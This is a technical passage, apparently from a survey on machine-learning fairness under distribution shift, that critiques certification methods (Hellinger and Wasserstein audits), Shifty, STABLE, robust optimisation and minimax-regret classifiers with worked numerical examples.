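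| Base rates, groups 0 and 1 | PPV, group 0 | PPV, group 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 0.30 (training) | 0.571 | 0.600 | 0.03 |
| 0.35 and 0.20 | 0.683 | 0.467 | 0.22 |
| 0.15 and 0.40 | 0.414 | 0.700 | 0.29 |

The gap in predictive value grows from 0.03 to 0.29 over the same intervals that moved the acceptance rates apart by 0.11. At the last corner, 70% of the people the classifier accepts in group 1 are positive, against 41% in group 0. A hospital that used the classifier to order an invasive test would test far more healthy people per case found in group 0 than in group 1. The gap in predictive value was also larger than the parity gap (0.144 against 0.106) in Asiaee and Aryan's synthetic example with swapped base rates.

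The formula only partly supports their claim that large changes in predictive value come from a high false positive rate (FPR) or base rates near the extremes. Suppose the share of a group with a disease rises from 1% to 2%, and a test has a true positive rate of 0.80. The predictive value rises from 0.04 to 0.08 if the FPR is 0.20, but from 0.45 to 0.62 if the FPR is only 0.01. The predictive value of a more specific test can therefore change much more when a condition is rare, so a hospital that screens for rare conditions should not assume that a low FPR will keep predictive value stable.

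There is also an impossibility theorem for predictive parity. It allows parity at two sets of base rates if the groups have the same ratio of TPR to FPR, or if the shifts meet a nonlinear constraint that Asiaee and Aryan leave unspecified. If no FPR is zero, the constraint is that the base-rate odds in both groups change by the same factor, because the odds that an accepted person is positive are proportional to the group's base-rate odds. For example, base rates of 1/5 and 1/3 have odds of 1/4 and 1/2. If both odds double, the base rates become 1/3 and 1/2, and a classifier that had predictive parity before still has it. Groups with the same ratio of TPR to FPR must also meet this condition, since they have parity only where their base rates are equal.

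### Certifying loss where base rates are equal

The formulas so far bound a fairness gap over a rectangle of base rates. Kang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, instead certify the largest average loss a model can have on any distribution near the training data with the same base rate in every group. They treat equal base rates as an ideal test environment, partly because demographic parity and equalized odds are compatible there. Another reason is that training data often carry the biases of whoever collected them, and a model that has absorbed those biases should do badly when the groups' base rates are equal.

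They measure nearness by the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The method splits the population into cells, one for each combination of label and group. Two groups and two labels make four cells, such as the positives in group 0. If the features within every cell stay fixed, only the cells' shares can change. When the shares go from p to q, the distance H satisfies

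H² = 1 − Σ √(p·q), summed over the cells

Fixed features also mean a fixed average loss E in each cell, which the auditor can measure on the training data. Equal base rates make group and label independent, so the new share of a cell is simply k·r, where k is the group's share of the population and r the share of the label. The auditor then solves a small problem:

choose the k's and r's to maximise Σ k·r·E, subject to Σ √(p·k·r) ≥ 1 − ρ²

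where ρ is the largest distance allowed. The answer is the certificate. It is exact, in the sense that some permitted distribution has precisely that loss. Computing it takes only the four cell losses and shares, so the model can be a neural network of any size.

The proof's claim that the objective is linear is mistaken, because k·r is a product of two unknowns. The problem is therefore not convex, contrary to the claim, and a standard solver could stop below the true maximum. The resulting value would not be a valid certificate. With two groups and two labels the repair is easy, because only two numbers are free and a fine grid over one of them is enough.

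The error did not visibly harm the experimental results either. Kang and colleagues trained small neural networks on six datasets, covering incomes, reoffending, health, law-school exams, crime and credit. They compared each certificate with the model's loss on 30,000 random distributions with equal base rates. With features fixed within cells, the certificate was usually close to the highest sampled losses. A second version, which also lets the features change, combines a grid search with a bound based on the mean and variance of the loss in each cell. The resulting certificate is valid for bounded losses but looser.

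If the error rate in every cell is at most ε, then the parity gap and the equalized-odds gaps are also at most ε on any distribution with equal base rates. This is because every group's TPR lies between 1 − ε and 1 and its FPR between 0 and ε, and with equal base rates, each group's acceptance rate averages its TPR and FPR with the same weights. The certificate doesn't guarantee such small gaps, because it bounds the average loss over everyone, not the error rate in each cell. A model that errs 30% of the time in every cell has a certificate of 0.30 at any distance. A model that errs 40% of the time in one small cell and 5% elsewhere is plainly less fair, but its certificate may be much lower.

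For someone worried about drifting acceptance rates, the restriction to equal base rates is the larger problem because it excludes the shifts that cause the largest parity gaps. In the running example, the gap reaches 0.11 at the two worst corners, where the base rates are 0.35 and 0.20, or 0.15 and 0.40. When both groups have the same base rate r, the gap is only 0.10·r, which is at most 0.035 anywhere in the rectangle. If the groups are the same size and ρ = 0.1, the certified error is about 22%, barely above the 21.5% in training. Both figures are correct, but the larger parity gap can't be inferred from them.

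The certificate can also fail to exist. If the training base rates are 10% and 40% in groups of equal size, every distribution with equal base rates is at least about 0.13 away in Hellinger distance, so there is nothing to certify for any smaller ρ. Kang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the training data are highly unfair. We can infer little about the model from the missing certificate, since the model may have identical error rates in both groups.

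### Certifying against changes in features

Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, bound the fairness gap itself over a ball of distributions defined by Wasserstein distance, the smallest average movement of people in feature space that turns one distribution into another. In their audits, a change of group or label counts as an infinitely long move. Every distribution in the ball therefore has the same share of people in each combination of label and group as the training data, and only the features within each combination can change.

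In the simplest version, each person may move by at most δ. A classifier's decision changes only if the person crosses its decision boundary, so the worst case depends on who stands close to it. For demographic parity, the signed gap AR_0 − AR_1 can rise by at most

(share of group 0 rejected but within δ of the boundary) + (share of group 1 accepted but within δ of it)

and swapping the groups bounds the change in the other direction. For equal opportunity, the auditor does the same calculation among positives only. Hence equalized odds, which no shift in base rates can disturb, may well fail here.

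A simpler and more cautious bound takes the share of the whole population within δ of the boundary, divides it by the smaller group's share of the population, and adds the result to the current gap. If 1% of people are that close and the minority is a tenth of the population, the bound adds 0.10 to the gap. All of those borderline people might belong to the minority, which is why small groups are hard to certify.

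Other versions limit the average movement instead of each person's. The auditor then finds the worst case by ranking people by how little movement they need to cross the boundary relative to their effect on the gap, and moving them in that order until the limit is reached. Finding each person's distance to the boundary is the slow step when the model is complicated. When people sit right up against the boundary and the limit is on the average squared distance, the extra unfairness grows roughly as δ^(2/3) for a small radius δ. Cutting the radius to an eighth therefore removes only about three-quarters of the extra unfairness.

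These audits address sampling error as well as shift. Ehyaei and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 records from standard datasets and found that measured fairness varied widely between samples, even when they kept the model fixed. They then trained 10,000 support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, on samples of 1,000 records from a dataset of home-equity credit applications. For each classifier, they computed the worst-case gap at a radius of 0.01 and compared it with the gap on the full dataset. The worst-case gap was usually larger, as it should be if it is to serve as a certificate.

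The theorem guarantees this with high probability once the sample size N is large enough. One condition is N > α²/δ², where α depends on the confidence level and on the number and range of the model's parameters. With 1,000 records and δ = 0.01, α would have to be below about 0.32, which is hard to achieve with a large model. The guarantee covers only the population that supplied the sample, so to cover a further shift of size δ, the auditor has to widen the radius to δ + α/√N.

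### Distance balls and intervals

The Wasserstein audits can't replace the corner formula, because they hold base rates fixed at every radius and so can't cover the forecast intervals. If nobody stood near the boundary of the running example's classifier, an audit with a small limit on each person's movement would give a worst parity gap of zero, even though base rates within their forecast intervals could push the gap to 0.11. Allowing label changes at a finite penalty wouldn't help much, because the audit would relabel people without changing their features. The new positives would then look like negatives, whereas under label shift within groups they would look like the existing positives.

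| | What may change | What stays fixed | What the certificate bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval on base rates | Base rates, within stated limits | Features within each cell | Parity or predictive-value gap |
| Kang and colleagues, first version | Cell shares, within a Hellinger distance and with equal base rates | Features within each cell | Average loss |
| Kang and colleagues, second version | Cell shares and features, within a Hellinger distance and with equal base rates | Nothing, though changes within cells have a limit | Average loss |
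| Ehyaei and colleagues | Features within each cell, within a Wasserstein distance | All cell shares, and so all base rates | Parity, equal-opportunity or equalized-odds gap |

A Hellinger ball lets base rates move, but a ball large enough to cover the forecast range also includes base rates outside it. Suppose the two groups in the running example are the same size, and drop the requirement of equal base rates. The smallest ball around the training distribution that contains the whole rectangle has a radius of about 0.086. If group 1's base rate does not move, that ball also contains distributions in which group 0's base rate is 12% or 41%, although its forecast range is 15% to 35%. This happens because the distance adds up changes across the population, so one group can move further if the other moves less. The distance also weights each group by its size. If group 0 were only 5% of the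 population, a ball of the same radius would let its base rate go anywhere from zero to about 77%. The ball therefore hardly constrains a small minority, which is often the group that a fairness guarantee is meant to protect.

An interval is also easier to justify than a radius. An epidemiologist can defend the claim that between 15% and 35% of a group will have a disease, but hardly anyone could say whether a Hellinger distance of 0.086 is reasonable. The interval is the better tool for a designer who has such a forecast and trusts the stability assumption.

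A designer who doubts that assumption can combine the interval with the simplest Wasserstein audit. If no one's features move by more than δ, then a group's TPR changes by at most the share of its positives who are within δ of the boundary, and its FPR by at most the same share of its negatives. Let η_a be the larger of these two shares in group a. Whatever the base rates, the group's acceptance rate changes by at most η_a, so over both kinds of shift together

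worst gap ≤ |D at the centre| + w_0·J_0 + w_1·J_1 + η_0 + η_1

If 3% of each cell is that close to the boundary, the running example's bound rises from 0.11 to 0.17.

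## Guarantees across a range of group proportions

The corner formula measures a classifier's worst-case gap, but a designer who finds the gap too large needs a different classifier. Some training methods take intervals as an input and aim to return a classifier that is fair throughout them. The two methods described here address changes in the population's make-up, such as a rise in the share of women among applicants. Their experiments vary group shares rather than base rates, but one method, Shifty, would also cover base-rate shift if its definitions are read broadly.

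### How Shifty works

*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) introduced Shifty, a method for designers who have no data from the place of deployment. The user names an attribute T whose distribution may change, such as sex, and gives an interval for each value's share of the population. Shifty assumes that the joint distribution of features, labels and groups stays the same among people with a given value of T. T need not be the attribute that defines the groups. For example, a university might require equal acceptance rates for men and women while expecting the racial mix of its applicants to change.

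The user also supplies a fairness requirement with a tolerance, and a failure probability δ, such as 5%. Shifty then proceeds in six steps.

1. It splits the data into two halves.
2. It trains a candidate classifier on the first half, minimising the estimated error plus a penalty if the candidate looks unfair at any mix within the intervals.
3. It takes one possible deployment mix and reweights the second half of the data to match it.
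4. It computes an upper confidence bound on the candidate's unfairness at that mix.
5. It searches the other mixes in the intervals for the largest such bound.
6. It returns the candidate if the largest bound is within the tolerance. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

The split matters because a search over many classifiers tends to pick one that looks fair on the search data partly by luck, and a test on the same data would repeat that lucky estimate. The split also makes the guarantee cover every mix at once. Training fixes the candidate before the test begins, so the mix at which it is least fair is also fixed, though unknown. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound at that mix is at least the candidate's true unfairness there, and the largest bound over all mixes is at least as high.

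The published formula for the error term in step 2 takes the lowest error over the possible mixes, although the text calls it the worst case. This mistake may make the search choose a less accurate candidate, but it can't weaken the guarantee, which depends only on the later test.

### The weights and a small example

Suppose a hospital group wants its classifier to flag at most 20% of healthy women. Let E be the event that a patient is a healthy woman. Shifty needs the average flagging rate within E at a new mix, so it multiplies each observation by the ratio

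w(t) = P(T = t | E) at deployment / P(T = t | E) in training

The user knows only the proposed share q_t of each value of T. Bayes' rule supplies the rest, because P(E | T = t) does not change:

w(t) = P(E | T = t)·q_t / [P(T = t | E) · Σ_s P(E | T = s)·q_s]

Let T be the hospital site, north or south. Each site supplies half the patients in the training data. Healthy women are 20% of patients in the north and 40% in the south, so a third of all healthy women are in the north. Suppose the north's share of patients may rise to 80%. At that share, healthy women would make up 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 24% of all patients, and two-thirds of them would be in the north. The weight is therefore 2 for healthy women in the north and 0.5 for healthy women in the south.

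The held-out data contain 900 healthy women, as follows.

| | North | South | Both sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy women | 300 | 600 | 900 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 63 | 72 | 135 |
| Flagging rate | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Weight at the new mix | 2 | 0.5 | |
| Weighted number flagged | 126 | 36 | 162 |

The estimated rate at the new mix is 162/900 = 0.18, which is within the limit. But Shifty tests an upper bound rather than the estimate. The version that Giguere and colleagues evaluated uses the bound from Student's t-test, which at 95% confidence and this sample size is

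mean + 1.65 × standard deviation / √900

With the weights, the bound is about 0.208. If the user's interval for the north's share runs from 20% to 80%, this is the largest bound in that interval, so Shifty returns no solution. At the training mix the bound is 0.170, so a test that ignored the shift would have passed the classifier. If there were four times as many women with the same flagging rates, the bound at the new mix would fall to about 0.194, and the classifier would pass.

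Demographic parity and equalized odds compare several rates, so Shifty computes a confidence interval for each rate and combines them by interval arithmetic. It divides δ among the intervals so that they all hold simultaneously with probability 1 − δ. The combined bound is valid but conservative, because one group's rate may be highest at one mix and the other's lowest at a different mix, giving a gap that no single mix would produce.

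### Results on Adult

Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on the records of black and white people in the Adult income dataset. The fairness requirements compared the two races, and the shifting attribute was sex. They ran 25 trials per setting with δ = 5%, drawing training samples of different sizes from the dataset. They treated the dataset as the whole population, so they could calculate exactly whether each returned classifier was fair.

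In the first experiment, the share of one sex fell from 32.4% to 15%, and Shifty received the new share as input. The table shows how often each method returned an unfair classifier after the shift. Seldonian algorithms use the same kind of held-out test as Shifty but assume no shift. The other three are existing methods for fair training that offer no guarantee under this shift.

| | Four-fifths rule | Parity gap of at most 0.05 |
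|---|---|---|
| Shifty | Below 5% | Below 5% |
| Seldonian algorithms | Often above 5% | Often above 5% |
| Fairlearn | 100% | Often above 5% |
| Fairness Constraints | 100% | 100% |
| RFLearn | 100% | 100% |

In the second experiment, the researchers gave Shifty only a range for the share, from 16.2% to 66.1%. They then searched that range for the mix at which each trained classifier was least fair. Shifty's failure rate again stayed within the tolerance, while the Seldonian algorithms were often unfair after the shift despite being fair on the training distribution.

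The shift did not cause the failure rates of 100%, since all of them occurred before it as well as after it. These rates also make the methods look worse than they are, because Fairlearn was not designed for the four-fifths rule, Fairness Constraints targets neither requirement, and RFLearn missed the parity tolerance by only 0.0175 on average. The comparison with the Seldonian algorithms is more informative, because they differ from Shifty mainly in ignoring the shift.

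Twenty-five trials are also too few to confirm a 5% failure rate in any one setting. One failure is a 4% rate, and a method that fails 11% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of no failures in 25 trials. The evidence for Shifty is stronger than any single setting suggests because the pattern recurs across sample sizes and fairness criteria.

Shifty needed slightly more data than the Seldonian algorithms to return a classifier consistently. The training samples ranged from about 10,000 to 50,000 people when Shifty was given the shift and from about 20,000 to 60,000 when it was given only intervals. Its classifiers were as accurate as the Seldonian ones, and with large samples they came close to the most accurate competing algorithms.

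*ReScience C*, a journal for replications, published two attempts to repeat this work. Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023), in *[RE] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, reran the original code with slight adjustments, which took 80 hours of computing. Agafonov, Matthijsse and colleagues (2023) gave their case study the prefix "[¬Re]", which the journal reserves for failed replications. This is a reason to treat the original results with some caution.

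None of these experiments changes base rates alone. Changing the share of women changes each race's base rate, because men in Adult earn over $50,000 more often than women. But it also changes the mix of men and women among each race's high earners, and so the distribution of those earners' features. Under label shift within groups, that distribution would stay the same.

### Limits of the guarantee

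The t-test bound is exact only for normally distributed observations. In the hospital example, each weighted observation is 0, 0.5 or 2, so the distribution is far from normal, although the bound becomes more accurate as the sample grows. Giguere and colleagues recommend a different confidence interval when data are scarce. Hoeffding's inequality, for example, requires only that observations lie in a known range, but it would widen the margin in the example from 0.028 to 0.082. The proof also assumes that the frequencies in the weight formula are known, but in practice the user has to estimate them.

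The search for the largest bound is also approximate. Shifty uses a numerical optimiser that converges to the global maximum in theory, but a real run stops after finitely many steps. If it stops at too low a value, Shifty may return a classifier that should have failed. When T has only two or three values, the user can check the result on a fine grid.

"No solution found" also counts as fair under the guarantee, so an algorithm that never returned a classifier would satisfy it. On a second dataset, of 43,303 students at a Brazilian university, Shifty usually found no solution when the researchers set strict limits on differences in error rates. The rival methods all returned classifiers in those experiments, and all were unfair more than 5% of the time. Abstaining was arguably the right answer, but a university would still need some way to choose its students.

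Wide intervals for rare values of T make abstention more likely. One racial category in the Brazilian data contained about 0.2% of students, or roughly 90 people, but its interval allowed for a share as high as 30%. At that extreme, each of those students counts about 150 times as much as in training. The bound then depends largely on a few dozen people in the held-out half, too few for any method to estimate precisely how the classifier treats the group.

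### Treating label and group as the shifting attribute

Giguere and colleagues say that T is often distinct from the other variables but "does not need to be". Suppose T is the pair (Y, A), with four values for the positives and negatives in each of two groups. Shifty's assumption is then that P(X | Y, A) stays fixed while the proportions of the four values change. This is label shift within groups, possibly combined with a change in the group proportions.

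This is a reading of the paper's definitions, and Giguere and colleagues do not propose or test this use. In their discussion of related work, they describe the assumptions of label shift as contrary to their own. The assumptions do conflict when T is sex or race, because the distribution of labels within each value of T must then stay the same, but they don't conflict when T includes the label.

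The weights support the reading. For group a's acceptance rate, E is membership of the group. If its base rate moves from π_a to π'_a, the formula gives

weight for positives = π'_a / π_a

weight for negatives = (1 − π'_a) / (1 − π_a)

In the running example, increasing group 0's base rate from 0.25 to 0.35 gives weights of 1.4 and about 0.87. The weighted acceptance rate is 0.25 × 1.4 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.87 × 0.20 = 0.41, which matches the straight-line formula. For a group's TPR, E is a single cell, so the weight is always 1 and Shifty makes no correction, consistent with the earlier result that equalized odds does not depend on base rates.

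Interval arithmetic is also less conservative here, because the worst corner of the base-rate rectangle is a mix that could occur. Shifty would therefore add sampling error and a training step to the corner formula. With a parity tolerance of 0.05 and a reasonably large sample, it would almost certainly reject the running example's classifier, whose worst gap is 0.11.

The user can't simply enter base-rate intervals, however, because Shifty expects an interval for each cell's share of the whole population. The base rate is a ratio of cell shares:

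π_a = q_1a / (q_1a + q_0a)

where q_1a and q_0a are the shares of positives and negatives in group a. If the groups' own shares are fixed, converting between the two kinds of interval is harmless. Otherwise the cell intervals let in extra base rates. Suppose group 0 may be anywhere from 40% to 60% of the population, with a base rate from 15% to 35%. Its positives are then between 6% and 21% of the population and its negatives between 26% and 51%. Those two intervals also allow 21% positives with 26% negatives, a base rate of about 45%, and 6% positives with 51% negatives, a base rate of about 11%.

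The repair is to give the optimiser the base-rate limits directly. The condition π_a ≤ u_a is the same as

(1 − u_a)·q_1a ≤ u_a·q_0a

which is linear in the cell shares, and the lower limit works in the same way. Shifty's proof needs only that the true mix lie in the set that the optimiser searches. The set doesn't have to be a box.

### Keeping overall acceptance near a target

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, start from the acceptance rate of the whole population. Write s for group 1's share of the population. If everything within each group stays fixed, the overall acceptance rate is

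AR(s) = AR_0 + s·(AR_1 − AR_0)

The overall acceptance rate is a straight line in s. The size of its slope is the demographic-parity gap, so the line is flat exactly when the classifier satisfies demographic parity. In the paper's example, a classifier accepts 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, so overall acceptance falls from 80% to 40% as group 1 grows from none of the population to all of it.

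The parity gap does not depend on s, so a designer concerned only with parity between these groups needs no protection from a change in their shares. Overall acceptance does change with s, which matters to a hospital with a fixed number of follow-up appointments, because it may want to flag about the same share of patients whatever the mix of groups.

Taturyan and colleagues therefore choose a target acceptance rate t and limit the average squared distance from it, over a range of values of s. Because AR(s) is linear, that average splits into two parts:

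average of (AR(s) − t)² = (AR_1 − AR_0)²·Var(s) + (AR(mean of s) − t)²

The first part penalises the parity gap and the second penalises an overall level that is too high or too low. By default, t is the average prediction of a classifier trained without fairness constraints.

Their training method, called STABLE, combines many simple predictors. It draws 30 values of s, the share of group 1 in the population, and trains a logistic regression for each, weighting the data to imitate a population with that share. A person in group 1 gets the weight s/p, where p is group 1's share of the training data, and a person in group 0 gets (1 − s)/(1 − p). The method also adds two constant predictors, one that accepts everyone and one that accepts nobody, so that some combination can always meet the target.

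The final step chooses how much weight to give each predictor. Let α be the list of these weights, which are non-negative and add up to 1, and let r be the list of the predictors' losses. The method evaluates every predictor's acceptance rate at m = 60 values of s and stores the results in a matrix M, with one row for each value of s. It then solves

choose α to minimise r·α, subject to ‖Mα − t·1‖ ≤ √(m·δ)

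where 1 is a list of ones and δ is now the allowed average squared distance from the target. The objective is linear, and the constraint limits the length of a vector. Problems of this kind are called second-order cone programs, and standard software solves them quickly and reliably. The price is that r·α is only an upper bound on the mixture's loss, so the chosen mixture may be less accurate than the best one available.

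The mixture outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each person. The guarantee applies to the average of these numbers, so it covers actual decisions only if the classifier accepts each person at random with probability equal to their number. Applying a threshold to the numbers instead could produce a different acceptance rate.

### What the uniform guarantee promises

For a mixture that meets the constraint, Taturyan and colleagues prove that, with high probability and for every s in the chosen interval at once,

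|AR(s) − t| ≤ (√δ + e_n + √e_m)·(1 + |s − mean of s| / standard deviation of s)

The term e_n covers error from the finite sample of people, and e_m covers error from checking only m values of s. If the values of s are spread evenly over the interval, the last factor is 1 at the centre and about 2.73 at either end.

The settings of their parity experiment on census data show roughly how large this bound is. The interval for s was 0.05 to 0.95, and √δ was about 0.0026, so without sampling error, overall acceptance would stay within 0.007 of the target. But with m = 60 and a 5% failure probability for each source of error, √e_m is about 0.15. If the largest weight on any person is 2 and the check uses all 80,000 training records, e_n is about 0.034. The guarantee at the ends of the interval is then about 0.51, which is too loose to be useful for an acceptance rate.

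Most of that looseness is avoidable. Because AR(s) is a straight line, its average squared distance from t depends only on the mean and variance of s, so a designer can compute it exactly without sampling s. This removes e_m and lowers the bound to about 0.10. The bound is still much larger than the deviations in the experiments, so those experiments are the main evidence that the method works well.

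### Tests on Adult, COMPAS and 11 states

Taturyan and colleagues first tested the method on Adult and on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending among US defendants. They reweighted the test data to imitate populations that consisted entirely of one group, and measured the larger of the two distances from t. STABLE had the smallest distance in every setting by a wide margin, partly because the rival methods were not designed to target t and the researchers tuned STABLE on validation data to reduce this distance.

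The results for accuracy were mixed. On COMPAS, STABLE balanced accuracy and fairness better than training with a fairness constraint or adjusting an ordinary classifier after training. On Adult, all the methods in the main comparison were within half a percentage point of each other when the criterion was equal opportunity, but STABLE lost more accuracy than the other methods at small parity gaps when the criterion was demographic parity.

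One reason is that predictors trained on differently weighted data can all have similar parity gaps. Flattening the line then depends on the constant predictors, and the mixture becomes less useful as they gain weight. Adding predictors trained on data with some labels deliberately flipped made more slopes available and prevented a collapse in accuracy on Adult. At the tightest limits on COMPAS, however, the same addition reduced accuracy under demographic parity. Accuracy also fell when targets were far from the unconstrained acceptance rate, and at the extremes it dropped to that of a constant classifier.

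The census experiment is more realistic because it uses real differences between places. The researchers trained income classifiers on 80,000 Californians and tested them on 11 other states, where the share of White residents ranged from 68% to 95%. They set a target parity gap of about 0.01, except for the robust variant in the table (described below), which ran at its fairest setting.

| Method | Accuracy | Average parity gap | Largest distance from target | Slope across states |
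|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.751 | 0.122 | 0.032 | 0.041 |
| STABLE | 0.764 | 0.052 | 0.015 | 0.067 |
| Training with a constraint | 0.760 | 0.079 | 0.055 | 0.146 |
| Adjustment after training | 0.753 | 0.040 | 0.069 | 0.217 |
| Robust variant of STABLE | 0.758 | 0.048 | 0.036 | 0.067 |
| Shifty | 0.651 | 0.006 | 0.403 | 0.042 |

STABLE stayed closest to the target and was the most accurate, but its parity gap was five times the requested 0.01. If only the racial mix differed between states, the gap would have stayed near its Californian value. The last column gives the absolute slope of a line fitted to acceptance rates across states, which should also equal the parity gap in that case. For the classifier adjusted after training, the slope was 0.217 but the average gap was only 0.040. The states must therefore differ in other ways, probably including base rates, and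 the theorem doesn't cover those differences.

Shifty had by far the smallest parity gap, but it lost about ten percentage points of accuracy. On Adult it lost up to 30 points relative to the unconstrained classifier, and at some settings it found no solution in up to half the runs. These losses look inconsistent with the small ones that Giguere and colleagues reported. The difference may be partly because Taturyan and colleagues tried parity tolerances down to 0.005, a tenth of the one in the original Adult experiment. Few classifiers that treat people differently from one another could keep a confidence bound below 0.005.

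For equal opportunity, Taturyan and colleagues test a different kind of shift. They change each group's share of the positives while holding fixed the overall base rate and the features within each label and group. This changes the groups' base rates. For example, if two equal-sized groups both have a base rate of 30% and group 1's share of the positives rises from 50% to 80%, its base rate rises to about 41% and the other group's falls to about 15%. But equal opportunity compares only TPRs, which by assumption stay fixed under this shift, so these tests provide no evidence about how acceptance rates diverge when base rates change.

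### Robust optimisation over group shares

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a classifier to minimise its largest loss over a set of possible populations. The set is often a ball around the training distribution, with distance measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Taturyan and colleagues argue that a ball large enough to cover realistic changes in group shares is too large to be informative. If a group is 20% of the training population and may grow to 90%, the radius must be about 1.15 to include that change. By the same calculation, a classifier that errs on 20% of people in training would err on 90% of people in some population within that ball.

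Lei, Gohari and Farnia (2024) avoid the problem by letting only the distribution of the sensitive attribute vary. When one group dominates the training data, a penalty for violating demographic parity tends to pull everyone's predictions towards that group's pattern. Their method, SA-DRO, addresses this by training the classifier to perform well under other group proportions too. It still penalises the parity gap but sets no limit on it, so it does not guarantee that the gap will stay below any particular size.

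Taturyan and colleagues built a variant of STABLE on the same principle, with the same predictors and the same values of s. It chooses the mixture that minimises

max over s of [(1 − λ)·loss(s) − ρ·(s − p)²] + λ·(parity gap)

where λ sets the importance of fairness and ρ = 0.9 discourages the maximum from straying far from the training share p. That discouragement is strong. The loss is linear in s, so if the two groups' average losses differ by 0.1, the maximum lies less than six percentage points from p, however wide the interval. The variant thus protects mainly against small changes in group shares.

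On the census data, the variant's parity gap and slope were about the same as STABLE's, but its acceptance rate was up to 0.036 from the target, compared with 0.015 for STABLE. On COMPAS under demographic parity, its fairest solution was a constant predictor whose level varied from run to run. The variant's objective doesn't tie acceptance to a particular level, which would explain both results. These results don't establish how well SA-DRO itself performs, because it trains a neural network and estimates the parity gap differently.

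STABLE would be harder to adapt from group shares to base rates than robust optimisation. When group shares vary, the slope of the acceptance line is the parity gap, and a classifier can flatten the line while still telling positives from negatives. When base rates vary, the slope within group a is J_a, so flattening the line would make the classifier uninformative. Robust optimisation does not require a flat line. A classifier's error rate is also linear in the base rates, so the same approach leads directly to minimax training over those rates.

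## Minimax training when label rates are known only to within an interval

Robust optimisation over base rates is easiest to understand for a single group with no fairness requirement. The designer knows that the base rate π will lie between l and u, assumes that features keep their distribution within each label, and wants one classifier that performs acceptably throughout the interval. The theory predates the fairness literature, and most of it follows from the fact that error rates are linear in π.

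### The least favourable base rate

With FNR = 1 − TPR for the false negative rate, the earlier formula for a fixed classifier's error rate becomes

error(h, π) = FPR + π·(FNR − FPR)

Every classifier therefore has its own straight line. The best achievable error at a given π, written E(π), is the height of the lowest line there. The lower edge of a collection of straight lines is always concave, so E is concave. As Wang and Tang (2012) describe in *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs*, the line of the best classifier for one base rate is tangent to the curve at that rate and lies on or above it everywhere else.

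Let π*, called the least favourable rate, be the rate in the interval at which E is highest. The best classifier for π* is normally the minimax classifier for the whole interval. No classifier can have an error below E(π*) at π*, so no classifier's largest error over the interval can be below that value. The best classifier for π* achieves this bound. If E peaks inside the interval, the tangent there is flat, so the classifier has the same error at every base rate. If E is still rising at u, then π* = u and the tangent slopes upward, so the classifier's largest error is at u.

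Minimax regret has an equally simple solution. Regret is a straight line minus a concave curve, which makes it convex in π, so its largest value is at l or u. The designer reduces the larger of the two regrets until they are equal, which happens when

FNR − FPR = [E(u) − E(l)] / (u − l)

The right-hand side is the slope of the chord joining the two ends of the curve. The minimax regret classifier is the one whose line is tangent to the curve and parallel to that chord.

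### A Gaussian example

Take the normally distributed scores from the earlier threshold example (negatives around 0, positives around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1), and suppose the base rate will be between 0.1 and 0.4. The threshold with the lowest error at a known base rate is

t(π) = 1 + ½·ln((1 − π)/π)

The curve E peaks at a base rate of 0.5, so it rises throughout this interval and the least favourable rate is 0.4. The minimax threshold is therefore t(0.4), or about 1.20.

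| Threshold | Error at 0.1 | Error at 0.4 | Regret at 0.1 | Regret at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.10, best for a rate of 0.1 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0 | 0.073 |
| 1.20, minimax | 0.124 | 0.154 | 0.054 | 0 |
| 1.58, minimax regret | 0.085 | 0.169 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 1.55, best for the midpoint of 0.25 | 0.087 | 0.167 | 0.017 | 0.013 |

At a base rate of 0.1, the minimax classifier has an error of 0.124, which is worse than the 0.10 error from rejecting everyone. Minimax training doesn't correct this because it minimizes only the largest error in the interval, which is 0.154 at a base rate of 0.4. The minimax regret threshold adds 0.015 to the error at 0.4 and removes 0.039 from the error at 0.1, which is worthwhile unless the designer has a special reason to fear the higher rate.

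Training for the midpoint of the interval does almost as well here as minimax regret training, with a largest regret of 0.017 compared with 0.015. A designer may not need minimax training when there is a single group, the interval is narrow and errors have equal costs. Minimax training matters more when errors have very different costs.

### Minimax regret for insurance customers

*Minimax Regret Classifier for Imprecise Class Distributions* (Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro, 2007) gives direct marketing as a case where ordinary minimax is too pessimistic. The worst possible market has no buyers, so the best response is to contact nobody.

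One of their eight real datasets comes from an insurance company with 9,822 customers, of whom 6% are buyers. Identifying a buyer earns 17 units, and mistaking a non-buyer for a buyer costs 1. They let the share of buyers range from 0 to 100% and measured the largest loss and largest regret of four neural networks.

| Training | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| At the original class proportions | 0.76 | 2.78 |
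| At equal class proportions | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Minimax | 0.02 | 16.32 |
| Minimax regret | 0.86 | 0.92 |

We can work out from the costs whom the last two networks selected. A regret of 16.32 out of a possible 17 means that the minimax network found about 4% of buyers. It kept its largest loss to 0.02 by selecting only about 2% of non-buyers. The minimax regret network selected about 95% of buyers and 87% of non-buyers. Contacting almost everybody is sensible when a missed buyer costs 17 times as much as a wasted contact and nothing is known about the market.

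If correct decisions carry the same loss for both classes, and the base rate may be anything from 0 to 1, minimax and minimax regret give the same classifier. The best achievable loss is then equal at base rates 0 and 1, so the chord between those two points is flat. The choice between minimax and minimax regret matters mainly when the interval is restricted, as in the Gaussian example, or when correct decisions carry different losses for the two classes, as in marketing.

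Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues also trained networks for restricted intervals. When buyers could make up anywhere from 3% to 85% of insurance customers, the maximum regret was 2.33 for the original network, 0.77 for a minimax regret network trained for every possible share, and 0.17 for one trained for that range. The network trained for the range had the lowest maximum regret, or tied for the lowest, on all eight datasets.

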